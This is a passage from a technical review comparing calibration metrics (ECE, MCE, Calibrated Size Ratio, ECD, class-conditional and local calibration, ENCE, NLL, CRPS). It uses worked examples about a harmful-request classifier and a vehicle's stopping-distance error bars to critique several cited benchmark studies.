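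The choice of label can also change which probabilities count as calibrated. Suppose seven in ten reviewers consider each request in a group harmful, and the evaluator uses the majority vote as the label. A classifier that states 0.7 for these requests has an ECE of 0.3, while one that states 0.95 has an ECE of 0.05. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) simulated this kind of problem. In one setting, ECE ranked 40% of model pairs correctly, compared with 90% for a version that accepts probabilities as labels. The right label depends on whether the classifier should predict the majority decision or the share of reviewers who would consider the request harmful.

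Using a proper score to compare recalibration methods on the same classifier avoids some of these problems. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena* that papers on the same method can reach contradictory conclusions, partly because ECE is sensitive to design choices. They instead rank methods by how much each improves a proper score across 1,791 pairs of models and datasets. On each pair, every method starts from the same classifier, so the improvement measures any gain in calibration minus any loss of discrimination.

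### When metrics weight errors differently

Two metrics can use the same predictions and the same gaps but combine them differently, for example by using the L1 or L2 norm, or by applying a cut-off that excludes small probabilities. Proper scores also differ in their weights. In Lavi and colleagues' ImageNet results, vector scaling had a better Brier score than temperature scaling (0.299 against 0.302) but a worse logarithmic score (0.878 against 0.872). One possible reason is that vector scaling gave a few correct answers very low probabilities, which the logarithmic score penalises heavily.

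Metrics may also favour methods that share their weighting or grouping. Nixon and colleagues compared ordinary histogram binning, which pools all classes, with a version that treats each class separately. The second metric below uses top-class confidences but bins them by class:

| Dataset and metric | Pooled histogram binning | Class-conditional histogram binning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.007 | 0.013 |
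| CIFAR-10, class-conditional ECE | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet, class-conditional ECE | 0.181 | 0.156 |

On both datasets, each method outperforms the others on the metric that groups predictions the same way the method does. A developer who recalibrates a system to reduce one metric should therefore expect the system to look better on that metric than on others.

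### When the differences are too small to measure

Noise matters most when the classifiers' scores are close together. Tao and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 and found a moderate effect on ECE before temperature scaling. After scaling, ECE doubled at 100 bins and was five times as high at 500, and the rankings at 100 and 500 bins were almost uncorrelated. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, because temperature scaling removes much of the true error and the noise in ECE grows with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 100 to 500 bins should therefore multiply the noise by about 2.2, and ECE rose by a factor of 2.5.

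A network's ECE rank before temperature scaling also barely predicted its rank afterwards. Noise may explain part of this, but temperature scaling also helps some networks much more than others. If an operator plans to recalibrate a classifier before using it, the evaluator should rank the candidates after recalibration.

Larger differences in ECE persist when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed average ECE for a model's original confidences and two recalibrated versions on 1,065 items. Under all five binning rules, the original confidences had the highest ECE (0.133 to 0.156), followed by isotonic regression (0.096 to 0.116) and temperature scaling (0.065 to 0.091). *Rescaling confidence* found that going from 10 to 20 bins changed one language model's ECE by about 13%, which could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

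An evaluator can check for noise by splitting the test set into random halves and ranking the systems on each half with the same metric. If the rankings from the two halves differ as much as the rankings from two different metrics, noise could explain why the metrics disagree. If each metric gives a stable ranking but the metrics still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in their targets or weights. But cancellation within bins can also produce a stable ranking that is wrong, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with different bin edges.

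## Which metrics detect miscalibration confined to one region?

Most of the metrics discussed so far average over the whole test set, so they can all understate a large error that affects few predictions. An evaluator can find an error confined to one range of stated probability, such as everything above 0.8, from the stated probabilities and outcomes alone. The error may also be confined to one class or group of inputs, such as requests in a language that was rare in the training data. Finding it then usually takes information about the inputs, because the group may receive the same stated probabilities as other inputs.

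### A large error on 1% of predictions

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 requests. It gives 9,900 of them a 0.01 probability of harm, and 99 of these are harmful, which matches the prediction. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.9, but only 50 of them are harmful. If the operator refuses only the high-scoring requests, half of the 100 refusals are mistakes.

With ten equal-width bins, the two sets fall in different bins. The first set has no gap. The second has a gap of 0.4 but holds 1% of the predictions, so ECE is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

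With ten equal-count bins, nine bins contain only predictions of 0.01. The top bin contains the other 900 predictions of 0.01 and the 100 predictions of 0.9. Its mean stated probability is (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.099, and its share of harmful requests is (9 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.059. The gap is 0.04 and the bin's weight is one tenth, so ECE is again 0.004.

| Metric | Ten equal-width bins | Ten equal-count bins |
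|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| L2 error | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| MCE | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The ECE of 0.004 is more than noise. A calibrated classifier that stated the same probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.001 with equal-width bins, so a significance test could well reject perfect calibration. But an evaluator who accepts any ECE below 0.01 would still pass the miscalibrated classifier.

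### The largest gap and the L2 norm

MCE with equal-width bins shows the error at full size because it doesn't weight bins by how many predictions they hold. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, consider MCE useful in safety-critical work for this reason, and they advise using it with adaptive bins. In this example, however, equal-count bins, a common adaptive method, shrink the largest gap to a tenth of its true size. The evaluator would need 100 equal-count bins to isolate the 100 bad predictions in one bin.

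The same MCE can be strong or weak evidence of miscalibration, depending on how many predictions are in the bin. With 100 predictions at 0.9, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.03 if the classifier is calibrated, so a gap of 0.4 is 13 standard errors. If there were only four predictions at 0.9 and two were harmful, the gap would also be 0.4, but a calibrated classifier would have a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. With several sparse bins, at least one large gap is even more likely.

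The L2 norm is less extreme. It gives √(0.01 × 0.4²) = 0.04, ten times the L1 value. The two forms are equal when every prediction has the same error, so a high ratio of L2 to L1 suggests that the error is concentrated. If a share s of predictions is wrong by g and the rest are right, then L1 = s·g and L2 = √s·g, so

s = (L1 / L2)²  and  g = L2² / L1

This recovers the true pattern, s = 0.01 and g = 0.4, from the equal-width values, but the equal-count values give s = 0.1 and g = 0.04, which describes the diluted top bin. Real errors are rarely this simple, and sampling noise affects both norms, but the ratio takes almost no computation.

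### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, this gap means that 50% of answers are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice the stated error rate. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) divides each error by the stated chance of an error:

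CSR = (1/N) Σ_{i wrong} 1 / (1 − conf_i)

CSR weights each wrong answer by 1/(1 − c), where c is the confidence, so a wrong answer counts 2.5 at a confidence of 0.6 and 100 at 0.99. For a calibrated system, a share 1 − c of the predictions at confidence c are wrong, so CSR is 1 on average. Overconfidence raises CSR above 1. A value of 10 means a calibrated system would be expected to produce these errors only on a test set ten times as large.

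To judge whether CSR is higher than chance would explain, the evaluator divides its excess over 1 by its standard deviation under perfect calibration:

σ = (1/N) √( Σ_i conf_i / (1 − conf_i) )  and  z = (CSR − 1) / σ

Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the normal distribution to convert z into a "risk probability", which is one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. This value isn't the probability that the system is overconfident, and a calibrated system can easily score above 0.5.

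In the example, a 0.01 probability of harm means a confidence of 0.99 in "harmless". The 99 harmful requests in that set count 100 each, and the 50 mistakes at 0.9 count 10 each:

CSR = (99 × 100 + 50 × 10) / 10,000 = 1.04

The standard deviation is 0.099, so z is only 0.4 and the risk probability is 0.66. CSR misses the error because the other 9,900 predictions have even higher confidence, and their sampling noise hides the excess. On the 100 predictions alone, CSR is 5 and z is 13.

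The evaluator can avoid this problem by treating "harmful" as the predicted class for every request and using the stated probability of harm as the confidence. The definition allows this, and the simulations in *Beyond ECE* include confidences near 0. CSR is still 1.04, but its standard deviation falls to 0.003 and z rises to 12.6. This version detects overstated harm. To detect understated harm, the evaluator would instead treat "harmless" as the predicted class for every request.

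Martin-Maroto and colleagues ran 8,000 simulations, combining ten distributions of confidence with eight calibration curves. When the true accuracy was half the stated confidence, z exceeded 3 in 99% of runs even on the hardest distribution. That fell to 30% when the overconfidence was milder and confidences clustered at both ends of the scale. Most of these curves err in the same direction everywhere, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether z detects an error confined to one range.

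CSR can also miss an error because underconfidence offsets overconfidence. If half the predictions have confidence 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and are right 85% of the time, CSR is exactly 1, while ECE is 0.125.

The normal approximation is unreliable at extreme confidences. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, all with confidence 0.99999. If it is calibrated, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one error. A single error gives a CSR of 10 and, under the normal approximation, a risk probability of 0.998. An exact binomial calculation avoids this false alarm. Even in less extreme cases, Martin-Maroto and colleagues found that calibrated systems exceeded z = 3 in 0.70% of runs with 100 cases, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution.

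Their results on real data show that CSR is most useful after isotonic regression. They trained decision-tree classifiers on fifteen datasets and recalibrated each classifier with isotonic regression and, separately, with Platt scaling. z exceeded 3 on two datasets before recalibration, on ten after isotonic regression, and on none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and one error at a confidence of 1 makes CSR infinite unless the evaluator caps the confidence. The same error adds at most 1/N to ECE.

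### Does the Balanced Brier Score reward true probabilities?

In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) argue that when a classifier is nearly always right, its right answers dominate ECE and the Brier score and mask overconfidence on the wrong ones. They fine-tuned language models to classify text and found them markedly overconfident. Yet these models sometimes scored better on ECE and the Brier score than logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method that is usually well calibrated. Their Balanced Brier Score balances the contributions of right and wrong predictions within each confidence bin, and it indicated much poorer calibration in the language models.

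However, giving right and wrong predictions equal weight removes the incentive to state true probabilities. If every prediction in a bin has confidence p, the right ones have a squared error of (1 − p)² and the wrong ones p². With equal weights, the bin's score is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

Accuracy no longer appears in the formula. As long as the bin contains both kinds of prediction, the score is lowest at p = 0.5, whatever the true frequency. Three systems that each state a single confidence show the effect:

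| System | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| B | 0.70 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.290 |
| C | 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.490 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but equal weighting gives B a better score than A because B is less confident, and it gives A the same score as C, which is badly overconfident. In the example with 10,000 requests, the score would not change if the true rate among the 100 high-scoring requests were 0.9 instead of 0.5.

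This could explain part of the language models' poor scores, because a more accurate and more confident model scores worse under equal weighting even if it is calibrated. When a calibrated system assigns 99% confidence to a set of answers, about 1% of them are wrong, and each of those errors has 99% confidence. Fonseca and colleagues' calibration curves also showed overconfidence and are better evidence of it.

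### Metrics that separate overconfidence from underconfidence

ECE gives the same value whether a classifier overstates or understates its chance of being right. Sumler and colleagues argue that overconfidence is the more dangerous of the two, for example when a system judges whether an aircraft can land safely. For two classes, their entropic calibration difference (ECD) is

ECD = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i) · log( p_i / (1 − p_i) )

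where p_i is the stated probability and y_i is the outcome. It averages zero for a calibrated system, and it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. If the true frequency is 0.8, stating 0.9 gives +0.22 and stating 0.7 gives −0.08, so overconfidence counts for more.

In the example, the 100 bad predictions contribute an average of 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 each, which gives an ECD of 0.0088 over all 10,000 predictions. That is 1.9 times the standard deviation a calibrated classifier would produce, so the result is borderline. As with CSR, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A prediction of exactly 0.5 adds nothing to the ECD, even if the event always happens.

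Sumler and colleagues also propose a simplified formula for more than two classes, but it can give a nonzero score to a perfectly calibrated system. For example, a system that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three equally common classes scores +0.46 with the simplified formula, whereas their general formula correctly gives zero.

Another signed metric drops the absolute value from ECE. The weighted gaps then add up to mean confidence minus accuracy, however the predictions are binned. The result shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but not in which region.

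Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, keep the two directions apart instead of adding them. For a bin with mean stated probability e and observed frequency o, their local index simplifies to

1 − |e − o| / max(e, 1 − e)

which is 1 for a perfectly calibrated bin and 0 for the worst possible gap. They average this index over all bins, then separately over the bins that overstate the event's probability and the bins that don't. For a harmful-request classifier, this separates overstated from understated harm.

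In the example, the bin at 0.9 has a local index of 1 − 0.4/0.9 = 0.56. The overall average is 0.996, but the average over bins that overstate harm is 0.56 because this is the only such bin. If 98 of the 9,900 low-scoring requests were harmful instead of 99, their bin would also slightly overstate harm, and the average over bins that overstate harm would jump to 0.995. The individual bin values would hardly change, so they are safer to report than this fragile average.

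Famiglini and colleagues found local miscalibration in a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its overall calibration index was 0.850, but the index for stated probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 was 0.205. That bin held only about 14 of the 624 test images. If their mean stated probability was about 0.45, an index this low implies that almost none of them showed pneumonia. Had the stated probabilities been accurate, the chance of finding no pneumonia in 14 images would be about 0.02%. So a sparse bin can still give strong evidence when the gap between stated and observed rates is large enough. Their fifth index, meant to show the balance between the two directions of miscalibration, is less useful because the values they report don't match their formula.

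### Errors in one class or group

All the metrics above can miss an error that affects one group of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 requests a 0.01 probability of harm. Of these, 100 are in an unfamiliar language, and half of them are harmful, compared with 1% of the other 9,900. The overall rate of harm is 149 in 10,000, so ECE, the L2 error and MCE are all 0.0049 however the evaluator draws the bins, even though the gap between predicted and actual rates for the unfamiliar language is 0.49.

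CSR is more sensitive here, at 1.49 with a z of 4.9, because 149 requests were harmful and 100 were expected to be. But it doesn't show which requests caused the excess. If only about 0.5% of the other 9,900 were harmful, the total would match the expected 100, and every metric that pools the groups would indicate perfect calibration.

Class-conditional ECE looks for such errors by binning each predicted class separately. In the previous section's ImageNet results from Nixon and colleagues, pooled histogram binning had a low ECE but a high class-conditional ECE. The table adds the values before recalibration:

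| Metric | Before recalibration | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Class-conditional ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 |

One explanation is that the recalibrated network is still overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel when ECE pools the classes. But sampling noise probably accounts for much of the 0.181. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. If ten bins each held five predictions with confidence near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier would average a gap of about 0.14. The two metrics also fell by similar absolute amounts, 0.052 and 0.043. The result shows that a low ECE does not establish calibration within each class, but it doesn't show how large the true class-level errors are.

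With two classes, splitting by predicted class needs far less data. In the 9,900/100 example, "harmful" predictions have a gap of 0.4 and "harmless" predictions have none. Averaging the two classes equally gives 0.2, fifty times the ordinary ECE.

### Grouping by the true class

Some evaluators group cases by their true class instead, which answers a different question. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from a European measurement-science project, compared eight ways of estimating the uncertainty of models that analyse optical pulse signals. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in recordings from a wrist-worn device. For one network, isotonic regression improved the overall ECE but made it worse within each true class:

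| Version of the classifier | All recordings | Without fibrillation | With fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.222 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.338 |

ECE, its equal-count version and smooth ECE ranked the methods similarly over all recordings, but the best method changed when QUMPHY evaluated each true class separately. QUMPHY concludes that a clinic may prefer a method with better calibration within each class, even if its overall calibration is worse.

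The class results don't support this advice, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show gaps between confidence and accuracy within each class. Suppose it diagnoses fibrillation with confidence 0.7 in a set of patients, 70% of whom have the condition. The diagnosis is right for all the patients who have it, a gap of 0.3, and wrong for all the others, a gap of 0.7. After isotonic regression, QUMPHY's classifier was right on 95% of the recordings without fibrillation and 36% of those with it. A confidence of about 0.7 in both classes would explain both ECE values. The classifier misses most cases of fibrillation, which is a serious fault but not the same as miscalibration.

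The effective sample is also smaller than the number of recordings. The 9,580 test recordings without fibrillation come from only five people, so differences between the classes may partly be differences between individuals.

QUMPHY's calibration curves group predictions by stated confidence, which avoids the problem with grouping them by true class. The curves show that the methods were overconfident before recalibration and underconfident afterwards, which ECE alone would not reveal.

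The class-specific Brier score, which Lane lists among the metrics for individual classes, needs the same caution. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical classifiers, found a much higher Brier score for positive cases than for negative ones and attributed this to miscalibration. But a calibrated classifier can also show such a gap. If 10% of patients have a condition and the classifier gives everyone a probability of 0.1, its Brier score is 0.81 for positive cases and 0.01 for negative ones. Giving positive cases more weight in training narrowed the gap in the study but made the overall Brier score worse. To test calibration, evaluators should use groups known before the outcome, such as the predicted class, the language of the request or the type of device.

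### Local calibration and multicalibration

An evaluator who doesn't know which groups to check can compare each case with similar ones. The local calibration error does this with a similarity function k:

local error at x = | Σ_i k(x, x_i)(p_i − y_i) | / Σ_i k(x, x_i)

The sums cover the predictions in the same confidence bin as x, where p_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Cases more similar to x get more weight. The maximum local calibration error is the largest local calibration error at any point.

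In the language example, if k is high only for requests in the same language, the local error for a request in the unfamiliar language is close to 0.49. If half the weight falls on other requests, the error drops to about 0.25. If k depends only on stated probabilities, it can't separate the group. Narrow neighbourhoods also contain few cases. With 20 equally weighted predictions at 0.9, a calibrated classifier would have an average local error of about 0.05 by chance, and the largest error over thousands of neighbourhoods would be much higher.

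Multicalibration is a requirement on groups that the evaluator names in advance. For every group G and every stated probability p,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in G) = p

to within a chosen tolerance. The groups may overlap, so one request could belong to "in French", "about chemistry" and "longer than 500 words". As Lavi and colleagues point out, this gives a strong guarantee for the chosen groups, but it may overlook others, and a large family of groups can require a lot of computation. Their own method instead forms clusters from the model's internal representation of the inputs and recalibrates each cluster, while pulling the small corrections towards a single overall one. It needs no named groups but gives no guarantee for any particular group.

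Checking more groups takes more data for two reasons. First, each group needs enough cases of its own. Detecting a true rate of 0.07 among requests with a stated probability of 0.05 takes about 1,000 labelled requests, as calculated earlier, so 20 equally common groups that don't overlap require about 20,000. Second, more tests produce more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate per group, a classifier that is calibrated in all 20 groups has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Keeping the overall rate at 5% means testing each group at 0.25%, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 requests per group, or 38,000 in total. If only one request in 50 scores near 0.05, the evaluator would have to label about 1.9 million requests to get that many.

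The evaluator needs fewer cases in total when groups overlap, because each request counts towards several groups, but more when groups are rare. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample has to be 100 times as large as the number of cases needed from that group. The evaluator can avoid most of this increase by collecting extra requests from the rare group. This doesn't distort the group's calibration curve, as long as the evaluator selects requests by group and not by outcome.

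### Which metric detects which pattern

| Metric | Large error in a rarely used range | Opposite errors in different ranges | Error in a group with the same stated probabilities as other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Barely, because few predictions are affected | Yes, if the bins separate the ranges | Diluted or invisible |
| L2 error | Better than ECE, if the range has its own bin | Yes, if the bins separate the ranges | Diluted or invisible |
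| MCE | Yes, if the range has its own bin, but noisy | Shows only the larger error | Diluted or invisible |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | Overconfidence only, and other predictions can hide it | Not reliably, because errors can cancel | Only if the group raises the overall error rate |
| ECD | Weakly in the example | Not reliably, because errors can cancel | Only if the group changes the overall error rate |
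| Brier score with equal weight for right and wrong predictions | No | No | No |
| Separate indices for overstated and understated probabilities | Yes, but unstable | Yes, if the bins separate the ranges | Diluted or invisible |
| Class-conditional ECE | Yes, if the range matches a predicted class | Yes, if the bins or classes separate them | Yes, if the group is a predicted class |
| Local calibration error | Yes, with enough similar cases | Yes, with enough similar cases | Yes, if the similarity function separates the group |
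| Multicalibration test | Yes, with enough cases in the range | Yes, with enough cases in each range | Yes, if the evaluator named the group |

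## Do the metrics agree when a system predicts a quantity with an error bar?

Many systems predict a quantity instead of a class. Suppose an automated vehicle predicts a stopping distance of 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. If its errors are normally distributed and the error bar is right, the true distance will be between 36.1 and 43.9 m (within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction) 95% of the time. If the errors' standard deviation is actually 4 m, the distance will be outside that range about a third of the time.

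An evaluator can't judge an error bar from a single prediction, so every metric pools many predictions. Some metrics measure how often the true value falls inside the interval, some compare the errors with the stated standard deviations, and some score the whole predicted distribution. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 metrics and found that they often gave opposite results for the same system.

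### Interval coverage and the CWC

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their prediction intervals. For 95% intervals it should be 95%, and a lower value means overconfidence. Coverage counts misses on both sides equally, although only a stop longer than predicted is dangerous. If the vehicle's predictions are 1 m too short on average, coverage falls only from 95% to 92%, but the true stopping distance exceeds the upper limit 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. An evaluator should therefore count misses on the dangerous side separately.

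A system can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) therefore starts from the width. Let w be the mean interval width divided by the range of the true values. Then

CWC = w, if coverage reaches the target

CWC = w · (1 + exp(η · (target − coverage))), if it does not

The evaluator chooses η, usually 50. With that value and a 95% target, CWC is w at 95% coverage, more than 2w just below it, and 5.5w at 92%. By chance, a calibrated system falls short of the target on about half of test sets, so its CWC can double from one test set to the next. CWC is also not a proper score. A system that reports zero-width intervals gets a CWC of 0, the best possible value, even though the intervals contain almost none of the true values.

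### The calibration score, ENCE and UCE

The calibration score checks many probability levels at once. For each level p_j, such as 10%, 20% and so on, the system's predicted distribution implies a distance that the vehicle should stay below with probability p_j. The evaluator finds the share of cases p̂_j in which it did, and adds up the squared differences, usually with equal weights:

calibration score = Σ_j (p_j − p̂_j)²

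Expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) instead asks whether errors are as large as the system says. The evaluator sorts the predictions by their stated standard deviation σ and cuts the list into B bins. In each bin, RMV is the square root of the mean σ², and RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ_b |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

Uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares the squares of the same two quantities, doesn't divide by the stated variance, and weights each bin by its number of predictions:

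UCE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |RMV_b² − RMSE_b²|

These metrics can differ widely on the same fault. Suppose the true standard deviation is always 2 m, but the vehicle reports 1 m on half its trips and 4 m on the other half.

| Metric | Trips with σ = 1 m | Trips with σ = 4 m | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCE | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| UCE | 3 m² | 12 m² | 7.5 m² |
| Calibration score, nine levels | – | – | 0.005 |

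The calibration score pools all trips, so the overconfident half and the underconfident half largely cancel, leaving a score close to zero. UCE detects both errors but gives four times as much weight to the trips with needlessly large error bars. ENCE gives more weight to the dangerous trips, whose error bars are too small.

ENCE can still miss an error that affects one group of inputs. Suppose the vehicle always states a standard deviation of 2 m, but the true value is 1 m on dry roads and 2.65 m on wet roads. If the two conditions are equally common, RMSE is 2 m overall and ENCE is 0. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) notes that the same formula also works with bins based on the inputs. Binning by road condition would give an ENCE of about 0.41.

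### Negative log-likelihood and CRPS

Proper scoring rules, which reward true probabilities, also exist for quantities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the logarithmic score applied to a predicted distribution. With normal errors, a prediction μ and a true value y, the NLL for one case is

NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term rewards small error bars, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ.

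The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the distance is at most z. In hindsight, this probability was 0 for every z below the true distance and 1 for every z from there on. CRPS adds up the squared difference:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

CRPS is in metres here, and it equals the absolute error when a prediction has no error bar. Both NLL and CRPS reward accuracy as well as calibration, as the Brier score does.

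### The benchmark of 26 datasets

Wibbeke and colleagues trained an ensemble of five neural networks on each of 16 real datasets (164 to 34,941 cases) and ten synthetic ones (1,000 cases each). They then ranked the datasets from best to worst by each metric and compared the rankings.

On the real data, two groups of metrics emerged:

- **The scoring group** contains NLL, CRPS, the interval score (a proper score that combines an interval's width with a penalty for misses), pinball loss (a proper score for quantiles), RMSE and sharpness, which measures only how narrow the predicted distributions are.
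- **The threshold group** contains the calibration score, two related measures of coverage at chosen levels, and ENCE, which agreed with the others less closely.

Coverage, CWC and UCE belonged to neither group. Some correlations between the two groups were moderately negative, so a dataset that ranked well in one group could rank badly in the other. The groups persisted on the noise-free synthetic data, but ENCE was the only metric that still correlated negatively with others. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the metrics themselves cause the disagreement.

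Part of the agreement may instead come from ranking datasets rather than competing systems. RMSE, CRPS and the interval score are in the target's own units, so a dataset measured in centimetres scores 100 times worse than the same data in metres. Wibbeke and colleagues divided each metric by its mean over the datasets for their plots, but this doesn't change the order of the datasets. Unless they also rescaled the targets, the metrics in the scoring group may agree partly because they all depend on the size of the target values.

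The test sets were also small. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases for consistent results. They held out 30% of each dataset for testing, so seven of the 16 real datasets had fewer than 500 test cases and each synthetic one had 300. The smallest real dataset had about 49 test cases, or about five per bin.

Wibbeke and colleagues then used four methods to recalibrate the systems trained on real data. Isotonic regression adjusts the predicted probabilities at each level, variance scaling rescales the stated variances, and GP-Normal and GP-Beta fit more flexible corrections. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved by more than 3% while another worsened by more than 3%. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

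### Four planted faults

With real data, nobody knows the true uncertainty, so this disagreement doesn't show which metric is right. Wibbeke and colleagues also simulated predictions with known error bars and added faults to them. A metric passed if its score worsened by more than 3%.

- When they multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9, the threshold group almost always detected the fault, and the scoring group generally didn't.
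- When they multiplied the standard deviations by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases, results were less consistent. Some metrics in the threshold group showed an improvement, but ENCE usually detected the fault.
- When they multiplied every prediction by 0.9, NLL reliably detected the fault, but other metrics in the scoring group showed an improvement. Most of the remaining metrics got it right.
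- When they multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9, NLL, ENCE, CWC and UCE detected the fault fairly consistently. The rest of the threshold group showed an improvement on about half the datasets.

They repeated the last test 100 times because random sampling made the results on small datasets unstable. CWC was the most stable metric across datasets and runs, and they call it the most reliable overall. They recommend ENCE for practical use, though, because it needs no penalty parameter and checks calibration across the range of stated uncertainty. The journal version, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2026), limits the preference for these two metrics to a "Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework".

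### What the 3% threshold favours

A 3% change means something different for each metric. The table shows the expected effect of stating the wrong standard deviation when errors are normal and predictions are right on average. These calculations ignore sampling noise, and Wibbeke and colleagues do not report them.

| Stated σ ÷ true σ | Coverage of 95% interval | CWC compared with a calibrated system | ENCE | Increase in NLL | Increase in CRPS |
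|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 520,000 times | 1.00 | 0.807 | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 4.5 times | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 97% | 1.1 times | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.99% | 2 times | 0.50 | 0.318 | 16.2% |

The CRPS column follows from the expected score of a forecast with stated standard deviation s and true standard deviation σ:

√(2(σ² + s²)/π) − s/√π

Shrinking every error bar by 10% raises CRPS by only 0.26%, so CRPS fails the test, which requires a 3% rise. The error bars would have to be about 32% too small to raise it that much. Much of CRPS reflects the vehicle's unavoidable error, which the fault doesn't change. ENCE has no such component, so it starts near zero, and its rise to 0.11 is a very large relative change. CWC multiplies the width of the error bars by more than 2 as soon as coverage falls below 95%. The 3% threshold therefore gives ENCE and CWC, the two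 recommended metrics, a large advantage.

A percentage change in NLL has no fixed meaning. The same 10% fault raises NLL by 0.6% if the true standard deviation is 2 m and by 37% if it is 0.25 m, because NLL is close to zero in the second case. Switching from metres to centimetres also changes the percentage.

A fairer test is how often a metric scores the correct error bars better than the shrunken ones on the same data. With 1,000 cases and a constant true standard deviation, CRPS does so on about 98% of test sets, and NLL and ten-bin ENCE do so on about 99%. A 0.3% drop in CRPS can therefore be reliable evidence, even though the benchmark counts it as no change.

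The benchmark's claim that NLL is largely insensitive to the error bars alone also holds only when the error bars are slightly wrong. Halving them raises NLL by 0.807, and doubling them raises it by 0.318. CRPS instead penalises doubling twice as heavily as halving. NLL's heavier penalty for small error bars is better suited to predicting a stopping distance, where an error bar that is too small can cause a crash.

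Sampling noise can also push a change in the score past the threshold. Factors that run from 0.9 to 1.1 average 1, so they change the share of true values below any predicted level by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the sampling error of that share is about one percentage point at the 90% level. The calibration score may therefore rise or fall by chance, and because it starts close to zero, even a tiny change can exceed 3%.

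### A fault that can improve the predictions

The test that multiplies every prediction by 0.9 has a different problem. Wibbeke and colleagues drew each prediction from a normal distribution centred on the true value y. Before the fault, the error has a standard deviation of σ. Afterwards, the prediction is too low by 0.1y on average, but its random error has shrunk to 0.9σ. The expected squared error is

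0.01y² + 0.81σ²

This is smaller than σ² whenever y is less than 4.4 standard deviations from zero. This calculation is also not in the paper. With a standard deviation of 5 m, shrinking the prediction lowers the typical error from 5 m to 4.7 m for a 15 m stop but raises it to 11 m for a 100 m stop.

For true values near zero, expected CRPS falls by almost 10% because the forecast is better, while ENCE gets worse because the stated error bars are now about 10% too large. Both results are correct, since the two metrics measure different things. The benchmark's designers can't count either result as a mistake until they decide whether accuracy matters.

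How often this happens depends on the target's units. The simulation set the standard deviation to

σ = max(0.05R + sin²(2πy/R) + noise, ε)

where R is the range of the target, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05R, and ε is a tiny constant. The sine term always lies between 0 and 1, whatever R is. If R is 100, σ is usually around 5 and the sine term hardly matters. If the targets run from 0 to 1, σ averages about 0.55, more than half the whole range, and multiplying the predictions by 0.9 makes most of them more accurate.

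When R is large, the noise also pushes σ down to ε in roughly one case in seven, so those predictions are almost exactly right and have almost no error bar. If ε is small enough, multiplying them by 0.9 produces errors many thousands of times larger than σ. NLL squares the ratio of error to σ, so a few such cases could explain why it detected the fault so reliably.

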